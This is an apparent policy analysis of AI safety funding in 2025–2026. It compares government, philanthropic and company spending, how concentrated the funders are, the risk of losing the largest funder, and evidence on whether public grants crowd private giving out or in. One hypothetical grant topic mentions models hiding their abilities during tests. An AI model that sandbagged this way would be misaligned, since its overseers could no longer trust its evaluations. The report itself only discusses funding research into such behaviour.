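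Regrants have little effect on the total. The three philanthropic funds most likely to pass on other funders' money are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they gave about $19 million in 2025. The low philanthropic figure excludes all of that money, which is certainly too strict, but doing so lowers the total by only 5%.

All totals exclude computing credits. The narrow column lists AWS's promise of up to $7 million in credits to the Alignment Project, and the broad column adds the $30 million American scheme that gives academics access to computing. Many smaller offers have no published total. In August 2026, for example, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests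 projects such as training a model to be better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them. A hundred grants of the full amount would have a list value of $5 million, but the credits could not be used to pay salaries.

The table leaves out the £200 million ($268 million) in credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab because the lab's work falls outside both counts. The credits would be three times the highest estimate of the total cash that governments gave to outside researchers.

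### Other governments

Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. Some of this reaches outside researchers through CIFAR, which also paid for the Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute due to open in early 2026. If the money is spread over four years, the normal period for Australian budgets, that is about $5 million a year.

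Singapore gave the job to its Digital Trust Centre, which the government had set up at a university in 2022 with S$50 million. If we assume the money covers five years, that is about $8 million a year. The centre also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust, so its money fits the broad count better than the narrow one.

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Both hosts are much larger public bodies with many other jobs. Allowing $5–10 million a year for each institute brings the row to $30–40 million. That allowance is a guess, as is the split between in-house and outside money for all five countries. Even if all $40 million went to outside researchers, governments would still give them far less than philanthropists do.

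### The ratios

The low case compares the lowest public figure with the highest philanthropic one, and the high case does the reverse. Both cases are a little unfair because they spread multi-year grants over their years on only one side. The last column treats both sides the same way, spreading the grants on both or on neither.

| Government money as a share of philanthropic money | Low case | High case | Same treatment on both sides |
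|---|---|---|---|
| Outside funding, narrow count | 5% | 17% | 7–12% |
| Outside funding, broad count | 6% | 23% | 8–16% |
| All spending | 29% | 52% | 35–42% |

The 7–12% in the top row is the most relevant figure for someone looking for a grant. It means philanthropists gave outside researchers roughly eight to fourteen dollars for every dollar governments gave them.

The bottom row is better for judging how much safety work governments pay for. Testers at METR and AISI may do nearly the same job, but METR's funding counts as an outside grant from a philanthropist, while AISI's testers are on the public payroll.

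If the private total includes company spending, government spending is between 6% and 28% of that total. This range shows that governments don't pay for most of the work, but company spending is too uncertain for it to show much else.

### How the ranking changes

| Way of counting | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house spending | AI companies | UK | Other governments combined |
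| Outside funding, narrow count | Philanthropic funders | UK | Probably AI companies |
| Outside funding, broad count, with 5% of Horizon's and UKRI's AI money | Philanthropic funders | EU | UK |

The UK is well ahead of other governments on in-house testing, and on the narrow count it also gives outsiders more traceable cash than the AI companies do. AISI's rank against individual philanthropic funders depends on which money is counted. Its whole budget for 2025/26, about $88 million at first and $92 million after a late increase, would have put it second in 2025, behind Coefficient Giving and ahead of Longview. Its grants for research on advanced AI, at $4–20 million, would have put it between fifth and eighth, near Schmidt Sciences and Manifund.

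If the in-house column also uses the broad count, the US figure rises from CAISI's $10 million to $55 million, the minimum Congress set for all of NIST's AI work. That is close to AISI's figure, although none of the extra money is for testing frontier models at CAISI.

Comparing spending in dollars also slightly understates governments' in-house testing work, because governments pay staff less than AI companies do. DSIT puts AISI's technical staff at over 100, more than a quarter of the roughly 370 safety staff that an outside count found at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but AISI's budget could be as little as 4% of what those companies spend on safety. Some of the difference is computing, which AISI partly gets from national machines, but much of it is pay.

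### The research budgets outside the table

The table leaves out the general AI budgets of Horizon Europe and UKRI because neither has a published figure for safety. This omission is worrying because the budgets are large. Horizon spends about €1.5 billion a year on AI and UKRI plans to spend an average of £400 million a year from 2026, or about $2.3 billion a year together.

If 5% of the AI money from Horizon and UKRI went to safety on the broad count, it would add about $113 million. Public outside funding would then be 26–53% of philanthropic funding instead of 6–23%. The 5% is an invented figure. For governments to match philanthropists, 13–23% of the Horizon and UKRI money would have to go to safety research, which seems too high given how much of it pays for robotics, data services and getting companies to use AI. Including money from DARPA, IARPA and NSF would lower the share needed,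 but people outside those agencies can't easily work out by how much.

Counts like this one may undervalue universities. McAleese discusses an estimate that academics contribute about as much to AI safety as funders linked to effective altruism do. It reasons that universities do so much work on related subjects, such as making systems transparent or robust, that the total is large even after a steep discount for loose relevance. His own best guess was about $1 million a year, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million. The top of that range is nearly 300 times the bottom, and most of the difference comes from what counts as safety research.

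Sorting the grants one by one would help more than arguing about the percentage. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving by assigning each recipient to one or two causes. The minimum for a cause included only recipients that clearly worked mainly on it, and the maximum added the full amount for every recipient with some connection to it. Someone could do the same with Horizon's project database, and the resulting range might be wide but would be based on real projects.

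### What 2026 does to the ratios

The gap between private and public funding is growing. Philanthropic funders expected to commit about $1.5 billion in 2026, or about $1 billion if the grants are spread over two years as before. AISI's published budget fell from £66 million for 2025/26 to £60 million for 2026/27, and AISI said it was unlikely to run another programme like the Alignment Project that year.

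If governments gave outside researchers as much in 2026 as in 2025, their $27–65 million would equal 2–7% of the philanthropic total on the narrow count. The public share of all spending would fall from 29–52% to about 10–18%. The top of that range would rise to 22% if £30 million of the £120 million announced by HM Treasury arrived before April 2027. If the money were instead spread over three years starting in April 2027, it would add nothing in 2026.

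Gates and Szakal put the increase requested for CAISI in 2027 at $17 million. That increase would add only about $4 million to the outside column.

### Published estimates of the whole field

McAleese's overview, updated in January 2025, is the best-known attempt to count funding for the whole field. He included only research on risks from advanced AI, not work on fairness, privacy or jobs, so his definition is at least as strict as the one used for the narrow count. For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. He put company spending at $32 million and academic research at $11 million, most of it from NSF. One-off grant programmes and individual donors bring the total to about $145 million.

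McAleese's company figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate for 2025. He assumed that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm called Conjecture had between 25 and 95 safety researchers between them, and doubled their estimated salaries to account for all other costs. That rule was sensible for a non-profit at the time, but it leaves out most of the computing at a company that trains frontier models. McAleese suspected as much when he called the estimate conservative. The safety teams have also grown several times over since then.

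He mentioned the British government's £100 million for the Taskforce but left it out of his list of yearly sums. Counting it at £50 million a year, converted at the 2026 exchange rate, would have added $67 million to the 2023 total and raised the government share from about 7% to over a third. Most of that money was for in-house work. In a field this small, one decision about in-house spending could therefore change governments from a minor funder into a major one.

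A later table accompanying McAleese's overview puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI safety funding at $63.6 million, but the funder's own figure is $168 million. An outsider searching the grants database for technical safety would miss unpublished grants and some fieldbuilding grants. The gap is a good reason to use a funder's own total where one exists, and to suspect that outside counts of other funders are also too low.

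The *AI safety funder bulletin* is the closest thing to a count of the field for 2025 and 2026. Its rows add up to about $554 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. It covers only grantmakers, so it excludes government money and companies' in-house spending. The 2025 total is close to the top of the philanthropic range given here because it uses the higher count for Coefficient Giving and doesn't remove regrants or spread grants over several years.

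Most of the difference in 2026 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which by the bulletin's estimate will give $250 million to AI safety. That estimate starts from $130 million in grants the Foundation had announced and its plan to give $1 billion across all causes. It could be right, but model safety is only one part of the Foundation's AI resilience programme, so a strict count of safety grants might be much lower. Even if all $250 million goes to safety, it is company-linked money and belongs in the same row as OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

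## Whether public money makes the field less dependent on a few funders

Government grants made the field slightly less dependent on Coefficient Giving in 2025. It supplied about 70% of philanthropic money for AI safety, or 62–67% of the total when government grants are included. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding the field, governments could probably replace only a few per cent of its grants within a year, and some of the people who lost money could not apply to public schemes. Public money protects the field better against events that hit several private donors at once, such as a fall in the value of AI companies.

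### The case for more funders, and the case against

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, would prefer two funders of Coefficient Giving's present size to a single Coefficient Giving twice as large. When one funder provides most of a group's money, a single programme officer can decide whether the group survives, and this affects the group long before anyone refuses it a grant. Lewars, who advises large donors, has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

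Lewars also worries about blind spots. Grantmakers who share an office tend to hear the same arguments, so a research idea that they find unconvincing may not find funding elsewhere. A funder's conflicts of interest also extend to its grantees, so Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic is a potential conflict for every group that Coefficient Giving supports. A scandal at one dominant funder would damage the whole field. Lewars points out that the FTX Foundation's collapse did a lot of harm, although the foundation provided a fairly small part of the funding at the time.

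Coefficient Giving accepts much of this. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it told other donors that it supplied a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that they could correct its blind spots and fund projects it had missed.

The case for a few expert funders is that good grantmakers are scarce. Only a few dozen people in the world do this work, so a new foundation would probably hire them from existing ones. It would then hold the same views as those foundations and make more mistakes in its first years. Separate funders also duplicate each other's checks and sometimes pay for the same work twice. Coefficient Giving can approve $10 million in 12 days because its staff already know the field, and a government panel would find that hard to match.

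Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will back a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of misjudging such a project and paying for it. The project's chance of getting money is then 10% with one funder, 41% with five and 79% with fifteen. But having more funders also helps good projects that most people underrate. If each funder has a 60% chance of rejecting one, five funders will all reject it only 8% of the time.

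So the disagreement partly depends on how many proposals would do harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and how many would only waste money. Lewars argues that the curse is a reason to have a handful of professional funders who share information, and he expects fewer than fifteen of any size. That seems right, although he runs an advisory firm and a fund, and says readers should discount his view because of that interest.

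Governments could add independent judgement without some of these drawbacks. UKRI and NSF already have review systems whose reviewers mostly come from outside the small circle of AI safety grantmakers. Over 150 outside reviewers read proposals for AISI's Systemic grants, for example. Such reviewers may know less about AI safety than Coefficient Giving's staff, but they are less likely to miss the same things.

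### Concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest-funder share, the part of all outside funding that comes from the biggest funder. It doesn't show whether the rest comes from one other funder or ten. The effective number of funders takes every funder into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share (1/Σs², where s is a funder's share). It is 4 when four funders give equal amounts and 1 when a single funder gives all the money.

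Suppose four funders have shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The squares of the shares add up to 0.42, so the effective number of funders is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. If a new funder adds 20% of the old total, the original shares fall to 50%, 17%, 8% and 8%, and the new funder has 17%. The effective number rises to 3.1, even though the new funder gives only a third as much as the largest one.

In the real figures, the field is more concentrated to begin with. The table below uses Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million for 2025 and the expected amounts for 2026. It counts the UK, the US and the EU as one funder each and all other governments together as one more. For these public funders, it includes only outside funding on the narrow count.

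| Case | Total | Largest-funder share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, philanthropic funders only | $500m | 70% | 1.9 |
| 2025, with governments (low estimate, $27m) | $527m | 67% | 2.1 |
| 2025, with governments (high estimate, $65m) | $565m | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026, philanthropic funders only | $1.53bn | 65% | 2.1 |
| 2026, with governments at the 2025 low estimate | $1.56bn | 64% | 2.1 |
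| 2026, with governments at the 2025 high estimate | $1.60bn | 63% | 2.2 |
| 2026, philanthropic funders and the OpenAI Foundation | $1.78bn | 56% | 2.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement in 2025 comes from Britain, which accounts for $52 million of the $65 million in the high estimate. ARIA and AISI choose projects separately, so they could reasonably be counted as two funders, but this would raise the effective number of funders by less than 0.1.

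In 2026 public money does almost nothing to make the field less dependent on a few funders, because private giving has grown so fast. A single new public funder would have to give about $530 million a year to raise the effective number of funders from 2.1 to 3. That is roughly eight times the high estimate of what all governments together give.

If the OpenAI Foundation gave the $250 million that the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates, it would reduce the concentration of funding more than all governments combined. But the foundation controls OpenAI, whose models the field studies, so less concentrated funding can come with a worse conflict of interest.

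The effective number also counts some funders as separate when they share donors. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, started with money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, who already back the largest funder and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, respectively. By contrast, counting Longview as one funder may make the field look more concentrated than it is, because Longview advises many donors who could each decide separately where to give.

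Totals for the whole field may also not show how much each group depends on one source. Suppose two funders each supply half of the money for ten groups. If every group gets half its budget from each funder, all ten have to shrink when one funder leaves. If each funder instead fully supports five of the groups, losing one closes five groups. The effective number of funders is 2 in both cases. A better measure would use each group's accounts, but few small organisations publish them in enough detail.

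### Losing the largest funder

Lewars proposes testing an individual group's dependence by asking whether anyone else could take over as majority funder if its main funder stopped funding it. He thinks the answer is often no for groups that Coefficient Giving supports. The equivalent test for the whole field is how much of Coefficient Giving's money governments could replace within a year if it stopped giving.

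Governments' funding for outside researchers totalled $27–65 million in 2025, or 8–19% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed. The government money already has recipients, so redirecting it to Coefficient Giving's former grantees would move the loss to other researchers. Only new or uncommitted government money could offset the loss.

The clearest source of public money is the extra £120 million for AISI. If AISI spreads it over three years and gives between a tenth and a quarter of it to outsiders, in line with its past record, they would receive £4–10 million a year (about $5–13 million). That would be enough to replace 1.5–4% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments, or about 1% of the more than $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026.

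ARIA could choose to do more. Its budget is due to rise by £80 million ($107 million) in 2027/28, and DSIT has said it will look for opportunities to raise the agency's allocation every financial year. But even if ARIA spent the whole £80 million increase on AI safety, it would replace less than a third of the 2025 sum, and ARIA has many other programmes to fund. In the US, CAISI's requested increase includes less than $1 million for grants, and Congress hasn't yet approved the increase. New EU grants would mostly arrive too late.

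Public money also supports a narrower range of work. Coefficient Giving's $351 million includes funding for training programmes and events as well as research, while AISI and ARIA mainly fund research projects. A government is unlikely to pay a group that campaigns for stricter laws than ministers want. If the largest funder left, laboratories doing mathematics would be more likely to find public money than the organisations that train their future staff.

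Multi-year grants would reduce the harm, provided that Coefficient Giving kept paying the grants it had already signed. If it signs two-year grants at a steady rate, the average grant has a year left to run, and half have less. Redwood Research and Epoch AI, with their large new grants, would have time to look for other money, but a group with three months left on its grant would not.

Other philanthropists could probably respond faster than governments. Longview and Macroscopic together expect to give about $450 million in 2026, and they can move money between projects without waiting for a budget or a law. Their existing grantees would then have to compete with Coefficient Giving's for the same money.

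Public money offers better protection against the loss of a smaller funder. The same $5–13 million would have covered 9–22% of what Longview gave in 2025, and all of the roughly $3 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave that year. But most of that fund's grants went to individuals and new projects, the applicants that public schemes serve worst.

### Who could use the public schemes

Three hypothetical applicants have each lost a philanthropic grant. An independent researcher wants £40,000 for nine months' work on whether models hide their abilities during tests. A non-profit with 15 employees spends £3 million a year, 70% of which came from the funder it lost. A university group needs to keep two postdoctoral researchers for three years.

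The table favours government funding by assuming that each applicant is based in the right country for every scheme and that the AISI Challenge Fund still has money. The times run from application to decision, except for the EU, where they run from the opening of a call to the start of work.

| Applicant | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Challenge Fund through a host: 2–3 months, probably for under a year | None without a host organisation | European Research Council with a host: about a year, for up to five years |
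| 15-person non-profit | Challenge Fund: 2–3 months, probably for under a year | NSF's general programmes: about six months, for around three years | Partner in a Horizon project: about a year, for around four years |
| University group | Challenge Fund, as above. UKRI grants: six months or more, for around three years | NSF's general programmes, as above | European Research Council or Horizon, as above |

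The independent researcher has the worst options. The Challenge Fund pays universities and non-profits, so she has to persuade one to host her, and its minimum grant of £50,000 is more than she needs. NSF normally pays organisations too. The European Research Council would let her choose her own subject, but she has little chance of winning its grants without a strong academic record.

Small private funders have less money than AISI, but an individual has a better chance of getting a grant from them. Manifund's regrantors can pay within days, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began offering fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026.

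The non-profit can apply to more schemes, but they are too small or too slow to save it. It has to replace £2.1 million a year. If it has six months of normal spending in reserve (£1.5 million) and cuts nothing, the reserves will cover the gap for about eight and a half months. The maximum Challenge Fund grant, £200,000 paid monthly in arrears, might arrive in time. A typical partner's share of a Horizon project, perhaps £120,000 a year, would probably start after the reserves had run out. Together the two grants would replace about 15% of a year's lost income.

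NSF could offer more, but it no longer has a programme for AI safety, so the non-profit would compete with proposals from across computer science. The non-profit could also do contract work for CAISI or join a bid for the next AI Office tender, but it would then have to answer the government's questions instead of its own, and there may not be a suitable contract that year. It would probably have to lay off more than half its staff before public money made much difference.

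The university group has the best chance of keeping its researchers. It already meets the conditions for most public grants, and the university usually pays the lead researcher's salary. The university may also be able to pay the postdocs while an application is under review. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) reports that American universities with doctoral programmes paid for 19% of their research from their own funds in 2010–2014. Most charities have no comparable source of money.

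Public schemes are therefore easiest to use for the people who have the most other support. A simple remedy would be a small public fund that decides quickly and pays bridging grants in advance to groups that have lost a main funder. It might rescue some projects that should close, but £10 million a year, about 3% of ARIA's average planned budget (£305 million a year), would pay for 50 grants of £200,000.

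### Whether public and private funders fail together

A second funder protects a group only if it's unlikely to leave at the same time as the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1%. If the decisions have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both funders react to the same news, the chance is 5.5%. A group with several funders can therefore be less secure than it looks.

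A crash in AI shares could hit Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff in the same month. Governments would lose tax revenue too, but more slowly. AISI has a planned budget to 2030. Ministers can change it, but they don't have to sell shares to pay for it.

Public funding is exposed to political and budget decisions. CAISI's mission changed in 2025 after an election, and a stopgap budget law has held up its expansion. AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024, but the government has since renamed it, cut its budget and moved it to another department. These events had little to do with share prices or Moskovitz's views on AI safety.

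Public and private funding may also rise and fall independently. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected commitments nearly tripled while AISI's published budget fell by £6 million. Two years of data can't establish a pattern, but a group with both kinds of funding would at least not have faced two cuts at once.

Public alarm may make government and philanthropic funding rise and fall together. Hürriyet Daily News reported that incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put governments under pressure to act, and the extra money for AISI followed. Philanthropists increased their funding in the same months. If AI seemed less dangerous for a few years, ministers and donors might both lose interest.

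When public and private funders share the cost of a programme, researchers can also lose both sources at once, as they did when NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy ended. The same could happen with AISI's pooled fund. A government may find it harder to criticise a company that contributes, and if the company leaves, the government has to replace its share or shrink the programme.

The Biosecurity Lab would be much smaller than ministers announced if the companies withdrew their credits, which HM Treasury described as "a vote of confidence" in Britain.

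The institutes' dependence on AI companies for access to models is a more serious weakness. AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because developers agree to it, and METR also relies on developers' cooperation. A company could withdraw access from both public and private testers, and more funding would not restore it. The EU is a partial exception, because the AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

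Research that doesn't need a company's help is much better protected. A mathematician working on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme can continue regardless of what OpenAI decides, and so can a university group that studies models anyone may download. For these researchers, a public grant is a separate source of support. A grant also removes the financial dependence of groups that test the newest commercial systems, but those groups still need the companies' help.

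### Whether public grants add to private giving

All these calculations assume that private funders give the same amount whatever governments do. They might give less because they think the state has taken over (crowding out), or more because they see a public grant as a sign that a group is good (crowding in). No study appears to have examined this for AI safety, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

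In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much a charity can spend. A £100 public grant then makes them give £100 less, and the charity gains nothing. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains why real donors behave differently. Some enjoy giving or want others to see them as generous, and many give only because a fundraiser asks.

The effect of public grants on private giving is hard to measure because the same event can increase both. After an earthquake, donors and governments both send more to the Red Cross, so comparing the two sums could wrongly suggest that public grants attract donations. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, after governments had set up their institutes, but rapid progress in AI is a likely reason for both.

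*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) gives the best-known estimate of how much government grants reduce private donations. It followed more than 8,000 American charities over several years and found crowding out of about 75%, so a $100 grant lowered private donations by about $75 and left the charity about $25 better off. Andreoni attributes about 70% of the fall to charities doing less fundraising after they won grants. Many charities set a fundraising target for the year and ease off when they reach it.

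A later study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities found that private giving fell by almost as much as the charities received in government grants, again mostly because they cut back on fundraising. People who gave directly, without attending a dinner or other event, gave more after a grant.

The crowding out seen among charities is a poor guide to AI safety, where fundraising often means sending proposals to a few foundations. A safety group that wins a public grant may well ask Coefficient Giving for less. But while a charity's donor who isn't asked may spend the money on themselves, a foundation with a budget for AI safety can give it to another safety group. The first group's private income then falls without reducing the field's total. Crowding out would harm the field as a whole only if donors moved their money to other causes.

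Other studies found crowding in, where government grants attract private donations. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, found this effect in a large set of non-profits' tax returns, especially for younger organisations. His explanation is that donors know little about a new group, so they learn more from seeing it win a grant. He found no sign that private donations affected government grants.

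Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found similar evidence from Britain's National Lottery. They studied over 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for grants of more than £60,000. Citizens' panels scored the applications, but sometimes a charity won while a similar one with a slightly higher score lost. The researchers compared how the winners' and losers' incomes changed afterwards. Grants raised charities' total income, and crowding in was strongest among those with incomes below £1 million a year. The benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award.

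These two results probably fit new safety organisations better than the American average does. But a public grant is less likely to change a specialist funder's mind, because Coefficient Giving's staff may already know more about a young alignment group than the government panel that funded it. The grant should therefore matter most as a signal to donors outside the field.

Reviews of this research disagree. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed lower private giving where government support was higher. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. The proportion of negative estimates doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show how large the effects were or how well each study dealt with events like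 the earthquake.

University research is a closer match for some AI safety work. Lanahan and colleagues followed 3,460 science departments, or close equivalents, at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding rose by 1%, funding from non-profits rose by 0.411% and funding from industry by 0.468%. They used earlier funding levels to separate the effect of federal money from other trends. However, they don't claim to have proved that federal money caused the increases, and the model failed one of its statistical checks.

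Those percentages amount to small sums. Federal money paid for 63% of the research and non-profits for only 5–6%, so at these average shares an extra federal dollar goes with about 4 cents from non-profits and another 4 cents from industry. The percentages can't be applied directly to AI safety, where philanthropists are the main funders, because a 0.411% rise in their giving would then be worth two to eight times as much as the accompanying 1% rise in public grants, which is implausible. The study also covered only departments with federal funding in all five years, so it left out the kind of new group that AI safety often depends on.

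*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, which tried to estimate cause and effect, found that an extra federal dollar brought in 33 cents from other sources, including state and local governments. The gain was larger at lower-ranked universities, which again suggests that a federal grant reassures funders about less familiar applicants.

DSIT uses a much more optimistic estimate that each £1 of public R&D spending attracts £2 of private R&D spending on average. According to DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025), the estimate comes from a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxford Economics, and the private money arrives over 15 years. *Unlocking Growth*, from NCUB, a British body that links universities and businesses, puts the long-term figure even higher but the short-term figure at £1.10 or less.

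| Source | Setting | Change in private money for each extra $1 or £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Payne | US charities | –$0.75 |
| Andreoni | Canadian charities | About –$1 |
| Lanahan and colleagues, converted to dollars | US university science | About +$0.08 from non-profits and industry |
| *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* | US university life sciences | +$0.33, including state and local money |
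| NCUB, short term | All UK public R&D | +£0.60 to £1.10 |
| DSIT, long term | All UK public R&D | +£2 |
| NCUB, long term | All UK public R&D | +£3.09 to £4.02 |

The British R&D figures are the least useful for this question because they measure what businesses spend on research. According to a UK government report, public money can cover part of the cost of projects with wide benefits, or pay for facilities that companies then use. If each £1 of public money brought in £2 of business spending, AISI's £60 million budget would bring in £120 million over 15 years, or £8 million a year. Much of that could go to AI companies' work on their own products, and none of it might reach an independent safety group.

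DSIT also warns against applying its related estimate, that £1 of public R&D produces £8 of benefits, to single programmes. The same caution should apply to the £2 figure, because an average over all of British science is a poor guide to any one part of it.

Results for charities and universities range from a $1 fall in private giving to a 33-cent rise for every public dollar. At those rates, $65 million in government grants, the high estimate for 2025, would change private giving by anything from a $65 million fall to a $21 million rise. Philanthropists gave at least $375 million, so even the largest fall would be less than a fifth of their total. Even in the best case, public money would still be a minor source of funding. Crowding out would be a much bigger concern if governments gave several hundred million dollars a year.

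Public money may already crowd in some private money in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half its income and has reached that limit, an extra £200,000 from AISI lets it accept about another £200,000 from Good Ventures, provided Good Ventures is willing to give more. The group would then have more money but would still get half its income from Good Ventures.

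AISI could use the lottery study's method to test whether its grants crowd in private money. It shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, so it has scores for the 41 it rejected. If the applicants agreed to share their accounts, AISI could compare how much private money the lowest-scoring winners and the highest-scoring rejected applicants raised over the next two years. The sample would be small, and some groups had more than one project or funder, but the comparison would provide the first direct evidence from this field.
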